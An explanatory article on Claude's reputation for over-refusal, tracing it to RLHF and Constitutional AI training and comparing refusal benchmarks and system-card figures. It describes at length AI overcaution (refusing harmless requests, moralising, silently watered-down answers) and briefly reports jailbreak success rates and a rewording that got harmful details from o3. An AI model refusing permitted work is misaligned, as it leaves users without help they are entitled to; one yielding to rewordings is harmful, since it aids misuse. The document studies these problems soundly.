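# Claude's reputation for over-refusal, and whether refusals measure safety

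## What a refusal is, and how Claude 2 became known for too many

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text in response to requests. Anthropic, an American AI company, first released it in March 2023. Like other commercial chatbots, Claude refuses some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and users have periodically complained that it refuses too many. The complaint first became common with Claude 2 (July 2023) and Claude 2.1 (November 2023), which were known for lecturing users and refusing harmless requests. Anthropic said that Claude 3, released in March 2024, refused less often. In 2026 users complained again, this time about separate filters that blocked requests to Anthropic's strongest models. Critics see the refusals as a sign that the product is timid, while defenders see them as a sign that it is safe.

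### Refusals and their neighbours

A refusal is a response in which a model declines all or part of a user's request because it classifies the request as harmful. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's report accompanying the 2024 models, describes the typical mistake as one in which the model wrongly classifies a prompt as unsafe and therefore declines it.

A model that refuses to help a user hack into a neighbour's wifi has refused correctly. If it explains how to do it, that is a missed harmful request, one the model should have refused but answered. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the model could have answered safely, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which is programmers' term for stopping a program that has hung. Researchers also call over-refusal false refusal or exaggerated safety.

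Partial refusals are harder to see. A model may write the crime story but leave out the crime, or give general advice where the user wanted steps. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic now wants its models to behave, includes a list of over-cautious habits, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. One is helping with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. The list has separate entries for needless warnings and for moralising at people who did not ask for ethical guidance. A model that gives the Python command and then adds a paragraph on responsible computing has still complied. Users tend to describe both partial refusals and lectures as Claude refusing too much, but a count of refusals will not include the lectures.

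A model may also decline to answer because it does not know. In its tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic counted such answers separately, as "unsure", and treated them as the honest response to a question beyond the model's knowledge. But a model that often says it does not know will sometimes say so when it would have been right. Anthropic also uses the word "refusal" loosely, including for cases that have little to do with harm. In a test of finding one sentence in a very long document, it reported that adding a leading phrase to the prompt improved recall "by reducing refusals".

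### How training produces refusals

In Anthropic's early research nobody gave the model a list of requests to decline. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how the behaviour came about. Paid raters held conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task they picked the better reply. On the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply, so that the researchers could explore its weak points. The researchers then trained a second network, the preference model, to predict these judgements. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that people would rate reply A above reply B:

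P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward is the preference model's score minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model, but the researchers set the penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

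Refusal emerges from this because it is an easy way to score well. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a provocative prompt. The model only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be useful, and the ratings did little to encourage anything more refined. Because the raters had marked the worse reply at each turn, the data contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of a skilful answer to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that would explain the harm and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", but they concluded that their data had made this behaviour very difficult to learn.

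Many of the early models gave these exaggerated replies to "all remotely sensitive questions", not just harmful requests, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers attributed this to training that emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Their measurements were consistent with that explanation. The model's harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. They partly fixed the problem by adding more helpfulness prompts to the training data.

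Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict. A preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, which means that it systematically favoured the wrong reply. Mixing the data helped, and larger models handled the mixture better. But the harmlessness prompts came from people trying to make the model misbehave, and the helpfulness prompts came from people with ordinary tasks. A harmless question with an alarming word in it, such as "kill", resembles the first group in vocabulary and the second in intent. If few such questions appear in training with a proper answer attached, the model is likely to judge them by their vocabulary. This is an inference from the design of the data, though the therapy replies fit it well.

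### Constitutional AI and the lecture

Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to remove the evasion. Their earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions, and a single objectionable query could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the raters, who had rewarded evasiveness. The new method replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a short list of principles, the "constitution", which a model applied to its own output.

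The paper uses the wifi request as an example. A model trained only to be helpful first recommends an app for the job (the researchers made the app up). The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply, it strongly advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The team ran four rounds of critique and rewriting on each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then trained a fresh model on the rewrites together with ordinary helpful answers. That model wrote pairs of replies to provoking prompts, and another model used a principle to choose the less harmful reply in each pair. These choices replaced the raters' harmlessness judgements. The team kept the human ratings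 of helpfulness and carried out reinforcement learning as before.

The researchers described the resulting model as "virtually never evasive", and raters found it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Some of that advantage came from new instructions telling raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older models had learned from raters who had no such guidance.

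A model that was "never evasive" could still refuse. The aim was for it to engage with a bad request and explain why it was declining, as the rewritten wifi reply does. Giving a real hacker the reason does no harm and may do some good. But if the request only looks bad, the same reply both refuses the user and scolds them, which is close to what people said of Claude 2. The researchers found that models they trained for too long became harsh, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model correctly said no, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk. These were research models, so the link to Claude 2 is only plausible.

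Anthropic responded by amending the principles. In a post of May 9, 2023, archived by Longterm Wiki, the company published the constitution it was using for Claude and argued that written values were easier to understand and adjust than values implied by large numbers of human ratings. *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity*, The Decoder's news report on the post, reports that the company made such an adjustment when the model became too judgmental, adding a rule against it. Anthropic therefore knew of the preachiness at least two months before Claude 2 came out.

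Colwell's *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude* reprints all 58 principles on the list. Three of them deal with preachiness. One calls for the less harmful reply but warns against any that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive", another rules out an accusatory tone, and the third calls for moral awareness that is not condescending or condemnatory. All three concern manner, so they would favour a polite refusal over a rude one, but they give no clear instruction to prefer an answer over a polite refusal. The closest the list comes to such an instruction is a set of permissions in brackets, which allow general questions about medicine, law and investment. Several other principles encourage caution by favouring the reply that would be least objectionable if shared with children, the one least likely to offend a sensitive audience, or the one suggesting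 an assistant "happy to be conservative". Nobody outside the company can tell from the text how training balanced these principles, but a model that followed the list closely could refuse a great deal and remain courteous.

### The complaints of 2023

When Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July 2023, it said the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test on harmful prompts. Because a test of that kind includes no harmless prompts, a model can improve its score by declining more often. Anthropic's main claim for Claude 2.1, released that November, was greater honesty, with half as many false statements as Claude 2 and more readiness to admit uncertainty. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is not, strictly speaking, a refusal, but a user who got "I'm not sure" on one question and a moral objection on the next may not have cared about the distinction.

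The best-known complaint is that Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process. Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed the refusal in late 2023, and OR-Bench, a later paper that introduced a test of over-refusal, cited their thread as an example of the problem. Around the same time, Claude 2 ranked below Claude 1 in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ranking is weak evidence that Anthropic had trained the usefulness out of its model, though people read it as proof. A duller style or a worse answer would lower a model's ranking just as a refusal would.

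Anthropic's report on Claude 3 provides better evidence. It prints several harmless prompts next to the replies of the old and new models. In one example, the user wants help with a science fiction novel. Claude 2.1 refuses on ethical grounds, while Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, outlines the book's structure. This is clearly over-refusal by the definitions above, because Claude 2.1 gave harm as its reason and the outline from Opus shows that a safe answer existed. It also fits the account of training, because fiction is full of subjects that would be alarming as plans. Two more examples are creative writing requests that, according to the captions, Claude 2.1 "tends to" refuse or avoid, which suggests a pattern.

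Examples like these show that a failure happens and what it looks like, and together with the developer's own confirmation, they show that users didn't invent it. They can't show how often it happens, because people don't post screenshots of the requests that went through. A large user base also produces many complaints even when the failure is rare. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a June 2026 news article about a much later model, cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If one in a thousand of them ran into an absurd refusal, at least 18,000 people would have one to report. Claude 2 had fewer users, but the same reasoning applies. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that refusals of harmless requests with rich context had fallen to 0.04% with that 2026 model, which is still enough to produce a steady supply of forum posts.

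A screenshot may also mislead about the cause of a refusal, because several different causes look to the user like excessive caution on Claude's part. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can fail once and succeed on the next try. An objectionable remark earlier in the conversation may have set off a run of evasive replies, a pattern Anthropic's researchers described in 2022. By March 2024 Anthropic was also checking users' prompts automatically. When a prompt was flagged, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to respond more cautiously, and it blocked severe cases outright.

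Anthropic used feedback from customers and users to assemble a set of harmless queries that Claude 2.1 had tended to refuse, and it used the set to guide work on Claude 3. This made sense as a way to fix known faults, but the set could not measure how often Claude 2.1 refused in ordinary use, because Anthropic had chosen queries the model had already failed on.

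## How over-refusal is counted, and what Claude's numbers show

Researchers measure over-refusal with tests because user complaints cannot show how often it happens. They give a model harmless prompts and report its refusal rate, the share it refuses. Models refuse very few everyday requests, so researchers use borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests in their words or subject. The refusal rate depends heavily on how hard these prompts are. Published rates for Claude 3 Opus range from about 8% to 91%.

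### XSTest

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTEST*, 25 for each of ten types. Some types use a word with two meanings, such as "coke" in a question about where to buy a can of coke, or a figure of speech, such as killing time. Others use an alarming verb in a safe setting, such as a video game, or with a safe target, such as weeds. The rest cover definitions, historical events, absurd questions about discrimination (such as why white grapes should not have children), and personal details of public or fictional figures.

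A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these prompts. To catch such models, the researchers added 200 unsafe prompts, which they made by changing as few words in the safe ones as possible. For example, they paired "kill a Python process", the request behind the best-known complaint about Claude 2.1, with "kill a person".

Three of the researchers graded the replies by hand, and two of them read each reply. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if the answer was wrong. They counted a reply that only offered an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, as a full refusal. Partial refusals included replies that objected and then answered anyway, such as one that called it unsafe to kill time at the airport and then suggested ways to do it.

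Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in July 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or almost 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. It did worst on prompts made safe by their setting, fully refusing 24 of 25. When asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, it recognised the safe setting but still refused, saying it could not advise on harming anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". The researchers attributed such refusals to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to certain words.

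Some of Llama 2's refusals were caused by its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, and most of those asked for private details of fictional characters. A small model from the French company Mistral fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe contrasts.

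### Anthropic's tests of Claude 3

Röttger and colleagues did not test Claude, but Anthropic ran XSTest on its models for the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. It reported that incorrect refusals had fallen from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic described the set as about 200 harmless prompts, not 250. It graded the replies with another model and by searching for typical refusal phrases, so its 35.1% is not directly comparable to Llama 2's hand-graded 38%. The comparison between the two Claude models is sounder because Anthropic graded them the same way.

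Anthropic also used WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots that includes ambiguous requests, political discussion and abuse. It split the conversations into toxic and non-toxic ones. A good model should refuse many of the toxic ones and few of the others, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which accompanied Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024, gives these results:

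| Model | XSTest: harmless prompts refused | WildChat: non-toxic refused | WildChat: toxic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 6.6% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.6% | 8.8% | 93.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.3% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7% | 11.0% | 96.4% |

On XSTest, Opus was the only Claude 3 model that clearly improved on Claude 2.1. Haiku was slightly better, and Sonnet was no better. The order is nearly reversed on WildChat, where Haiku refused the fewest non-toxic requests and Opus the most. A larger model may be better at recognizing when a word like "kill" is harmless, which is most of what XSTest measures. WildChat's real conversations contain other reasons to refuse, and some of those refusals may be correct, since a user can ask for something harmful without using toxic language.

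Anthropic's third test used queries it had compiled from feedback about Claude 2.1's refusals. Almost any successor would score better than Claude 2.1 on those queries, so the test could not measure how far over-refusal had fallen overall.

By the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, XSTest left little room to measure further improvement. The model's refusal rate of 1.7% amounts to three or four prompts, and Meta's Llama 3 70B also answered nearly all of the questions.

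### OR-Bench

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) automated the prompt writing for *OR-Bench*, which produced harder prompts in much larger numbers. They first had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 plainly harmful requests in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy, hate and self-harm. They removed duplicates and then had the same model turn each request into five harmless ones that other models would still be likely to refuse.

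The early rewrites relied on obvious tricks. One changed "How to steal a car" to a request for the steps to steal a car in a movie, and another added a clause about complying with the law to a request about bombs. The researchers instructed Mixtral to avoid such wording and showed it five good examples. With the examples, it could turn a question about killing a person into one about making a realistic prop knife for a play.

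Some rewrites remained harmful, so the researchers screened them with OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model wrote out its reasoning before classifying a prompt, and the researchers kept the prompts that at least two models classified as safe. They then ran the flagged prompts through a small Mistral model without safety moderation and kept those whose answers the screening models classified as safe. This recovered prompts that merely contained an alarming word. It may also have let in some harmful ones, since a small model can give a harmless answer to a dangerous question because it lacks the dangerous information.

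About 80,000 prompts remained. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them, compared with 49% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the Claude 3 models, Haiku refused the most prompts and Opus the fewest.

For this full set, the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot provide". When they compared the results with GPT-4's classification of the replies, the two differed by 2.4% for a later GPT-3.5 model and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. But the list also includes "It's important to note" and "I understand", which can open a good answer. The error could be larger for a model known for lecturing, as Claude 2.1 was.

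### How 9% and 91% can both be true

Cui and colleagues also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that their judges had passed as safe but that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. For comparison, they tested the models on about 600 harmful prompts. They ran every model without a system prompt and used GPT-4 to grade the replies to both sets. The table shows some of the results, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

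| Model | Hard safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% | 37.9% |
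| GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 15.1% |

Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's run of XSTest and 91% of those in the hard set. These figures are consistent because the hard set leaves out nearly everything that leading models answer. The hard set is about 1.25% of the size of the full set, so if Opus had refused 91% of the hard prompts and nothing else, its rate on all 80,000 would have been 1.1%. We can therefore infer very little from the 91% about how Opus handles borderline prompts in general. Cui and colleagues say that the selection amplifies the hard-set rates and that the full set is a better guide to normal use. Even the full set consists entirely of prompts designed to provoke refusals, so Claude 2.1's 73% refusal rate does not mean that it refused 73% of its users' requests.

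The selection also favours later models. The researchers chose the hard prompts using older models' refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out while they were building the test, was probably not one of those models. This may explain some of the fall from 91.0% to 43.8%. The improvement itself is real, since the same two models went from 8.3% to 1.7% on XSTest, whose prompts were not chosen using any model's refusals.

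Some of the hard prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimated that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their judges are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that could be some 1,400 prompts, which is more than the whole hard set contains. Cautious models would be especially likely to refuse these prompts, so unless later checks removed them, they are probably more common in the hard set than in the full one, and some of the refusals there were correct. The estimate is rough because it comes from a check of 100 labelling tasks, in which the judges wrongly passed 16% of the harmful prompts. The published percentages fit a sample with 25 harmful prompts, so the 16% would be four mistakes.

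### Refusing harmful and harmless prompts together

Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The Spearman rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means both rates rank the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Many of the models are versions of another model on the list, so they provide less evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

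The exceptions show that a model's over-refusal rate does not determine how many harmful requests it answers. GPT-4-turbo and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard safe prompts, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered more than ten times as many harmful ones. Llama 3 70B refused more safe prompts than GPT-4-turbo and also answered more harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less than half as many safe prompts as Claude 3 Opus, while the share of harmful prompts it answered was 3.0%, compared with 1.9% for Opus, a difference of about seven prompts.

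A single model can also be stricter about some subjects than others. Claude 3 Opus refused at least 90% of the hard safe prompts in nine of the ten categories, but only 39.2% of those about sex. It also answered 11.4% of the harmful sexual prompts, a far higher share than in any other category.

A system prompt can change how often a model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts. When the researchers used one to tell GPT-3.5-turbo to be safe as well as helpful, it refused around 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. With Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. Companies usually give the chatbots they sell a system prompt, so refusal rates measured without one may not match what their customers see.

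### Who decides what is harmless

Anthropic counts a refusal as incorrect when the model wrongly judges that a prompt breaks the company's usage policy. Cui and colleagues count any refusal as incorrect if a safe and plausible answer was possible, a definition they took from OpenAI, Google and Meta. These definitions can classify the same refusal differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI advises answering, although a thief could use the same information, and dealing with misuse through action against the user's account. Under a definition like Anthropic's, a company with a stricter policy could count a refusal here as correct.

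The researchers tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it because they found it overly conservative and it agreed less often with the other three models. If they had used it, some prompts that it considered harmful might have been dropped from the test, and its measured over-refusal would probably have been lower. The researchers later cited its strictness as a judge to support their finding that it over-refuses. This support is weaker than it looks, because a model with a stricter standard will flag more prompts as a judge and refuse more as an assistant, and neither result shows whether that standard is too strict.

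Some prompts are hard to judge. One asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, which could come from someone worried about burglars or someone hiding money from a creditor. The researchers tried human raters, who disagreed substantially, perhaps because some lacked the knowledge to judge a prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three judges and still refused 88% of the hard set. Either the other two outvoted it on many of those prompts, or it judged them safe and refused them anyway.

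This disagreement matters less for XSTest, whose prompts are meant to be clearly safe. Few people would defend refusing to say where to buy a can of coke, for example. Results on harder tests depend more on the opinions of whoever labelled the prompts.

### Figures in later system cards

Anthropic now reports over-refusal in its system cards, the documents on abilities and safety tests that it publishes with its models. The rates are far lower than those above. The LessWrong post *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety* gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. It describes the Opus 4.5 rate as an important step backwards, though still acceptable. The refusals were mainly for prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

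These rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones from XSTest or OR-Bench, because the prompts differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43.8% comes from prompts that several models had already refused, while Sonnet 4.5's 0.05% comes from Anthropic's own set of harmless requests. Comparisons with other companies have the same problem. OR-Bench gave every company's models the same prompts, but the newest models it tested date from 2024, so its ranking is a poor guide to the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell now.

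Anthropic's own tests have also changed over time. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 97.27% of harmful requests and Opus 4.1 to 98.76%, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%. Because scores had so little room left to improve, Anthropic added harder, experimental tests in a February 2026 system card. The test categories then changed with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of that model's card, lists a new category for illegal and controlled substances, separate categories for self-harm and eating disorders, and a merger of two child-safety categories. Mythos Preview scored 97.84% on harmful requests, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, though some of the difference could come from the new mix of prompts.

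Anthropic describes over-refusal in its later models as low, and placed Opus 5 among the recent models that over-refuse least. The exception is Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests there much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A security engineer would notice the extra refusals at once, but an average over all subjects would hide them.

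Sonnet 5 also tends to ask what a requested item is for before it starts work. In a test with one prompt and one reply, a grader has to decide whether such a question counts as a refusal, even though a one-sentence answer from the user might settle the matter. XSB (Exaggerated Safety Benchmark), released in 2025, also uses single prompts, but MS-XSB, a related test from the same year, uses conversations of several turns, so the user can answer the question.

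Since June 2026, a low refusal rate for the model has no longer meant that users get its answers. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But separate safeguard filters also screen requests to Fable 5, and they trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When a filter flags a request, another model can answer it instead, which is called a fallback. With Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A count of refusals misses these fallbacks because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model than the one they chose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same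 underlying model with different safeguards. A refusal rate for that model alone would therefore be the same for both products, even though a biologist using both could notice a difference.

Outside testers have scored fallbacks differently. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and it included the weaker model's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On biology and cybersecurity questions, Vals AI recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100%.

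## Does refusing more make a model safer?

People who treat a high refusal rate as a sign of safety usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Some requests enable people to do harm.
2. Refusing those requests prevents some of the harm.
3. Safety tests contain a fair sample of such requests.
4. So a model that refuses more of them is safer.

The argument is only about refusals of harmful requests. A single refusal rate for all requests also counts refusals of harmless ones, so it can hide a large difference between two models.

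### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. Model A refuses all 10, along with 10 harmless requests. Model B refuses 2 harmful requests and 18 harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 10) | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 990) | 10 | 18 |
| Refusal rate, all requests | 2% | 2% |
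| Harmful requests answered | 0 | 8 |
| Over-refusal rate | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Both models refuse 2% of requests, but B is worse in every way that might matter to a user or regulator. A third model that refused all 10 harmful requests and 90 harmless ones would have a refusal rate of 10%, five times A's, but would prevent no more harm than A.

A model's overall refusal rate is some evidence of its safety, because models that refused more harmful prompts on OR-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a correlation of 0.89). But comparing two particular models requires knowing both how often each one answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones.

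They also need to know how serious the errors are. If *s* is the expected harm from answering a given harmful request, and *c* is the average cost of refusing a harmless one, then

total cost = (sum of *s* over the harmful requests answered) + *c* × (number of harmless requests refused)

Suppose a stricter version of a model refuses one more harmful request but also refuses 50 more harmless ones. The change is worth making only if refusing the harmful request prevents more than 50 times the harm done by refusing a harmless one. That probably isn't true if the harmful request is for an insulting joke, but refusing to help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would be worth far more than 50 mistaken refusals. There are no agreed values for these harms, which is a good reason to report error rates separately for each subject.

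In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues make a similar argument without numbers. They treat failing to help as a real drawback, though sometimes a justified one, and reject the idea that refusing is automatically safe. They ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and help with others even if most senders mean harm, because little harm could result. They generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, except where mistakes would be severe enough that predictable behaviour matters more.

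### Whether a refusal prevents harm

Few people doubt that some requests are dangerous. In an October 2026 reply to a critic of Anthropic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which are experiments on how much a model improves people's performance at biological tasks. He also wrote that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He was defending Anthropic's record, so he had an interest in making the threat sound serious, but he was also describing safeguards that he said cost the company money. Much of what safety tests label harmful is far milder than bioweapons misuse.

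A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have added something to what the person could easily find elsewhere. Refusing to explain in general terms how pickpockets work protects almost nobody, because crime novels describe it. Refusing to work out why someone's attempt at a weapon failed could matter much more, because library books don't cover that person's particular mistake. If another chatbot gives the same answer, the refusal only delays the person by a few minutes. Refusals by the most capable models are harder to get around, because those models can give help that weaker ones can't, but this advantage lasts only until the others catch up.

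The refusal also has to hold when the person tries again. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around them. In the tests on biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 24 tries on the first model and 11 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that blocks one version of an attack will often block the next, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

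Gray Swan ran a public contest that November in which 4,508 people tried to break 26 models, and 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. Safeguards can therefore prevent much harm without being unbreakable, since many would-be criminals are less patient than contest entrants, and a company can close an account after repeated attempts. But how often a model refuses plainly worded harmful requests is a poor guide to how it will fare against someone who persists.

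Sometimes a person can get harmful information from a model without a jailbreak, just by wording the request differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. Both were for the same technical details for setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. The refusal didn't protect the information, because the first wording was enough to get it.

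### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI blamed this failure on training that taught models to sort requests into good and bad. Many requests in biology and cybersecurity are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful applications, and a general answer may be safe even when a detailed one is not. With that training, OpenAI had to either refuse such requests or risk giving dangerous details.

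Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one grader scores each reply for safety (*s*, here a score from 0 to 1) and another for helpfulness (*h*, also from 0 to 1). The reward is their product:

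*r* = *h* × *s*

As an illustration, a detailed and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving it a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, giving it a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with useful alternatives might get a reward of 0.6. Anthropic's 2022 training, by contrast, tended to reward bare refusals.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Previously the model refused requests that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Now the policy asks it to judge whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves steal cars now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. The model is still supposed to refuse if the user says they intend to hurt someone, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

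The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. It was also more helpful. Because these two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained a smaller pair that differed only in the type of safety training. In that comparison, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, but the researchers thought these cases probably involved less serious harms.

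The mistakes also became less serious. Among the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful.

Most of these grades came from OpenAI's own models, but the researchers also hired people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts without showing them the company's policy. In the controlled pair, these reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safety gain is small, but the result still counts against the argument that more refusal means more safety, because the model trained to give fewer bare refusals was at least as safe as the one trained to refuse.

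A possible weakness of the method is that the graders score one reply at a time, so someone might gather several harmless overviews that together are more useful than any one of them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative, and proposes leaving the line between answering and refusing where it is and adding explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. Anthropic had moved some way towards OpenAI's approach by early 2025. Yuan and colleagues cite its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes a preference for more helpful replies that still comply with policy.

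All this makes refusals harder to count. GPT-5 begins its reply to the firework question by apologising and declining to give specifics, but then recommends safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. A program that searches for apologies would count both this reply and o3's one-line reply to the suspicious wording as refusals.

### Whether the tests contain a fair sample

A model can refuse nearly every plainly harmful request in a test and still fail on the disguised or ambiguous ones that a careful criminal would send. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, uses 500 harder prompts written by experts. They cover weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial activity, and each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. Graders answer yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains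 particular harmful information, and their answers produce a risk score from 0 to 100. A separate score records how often the model refuses the harmless prompts. Lower is better for both.

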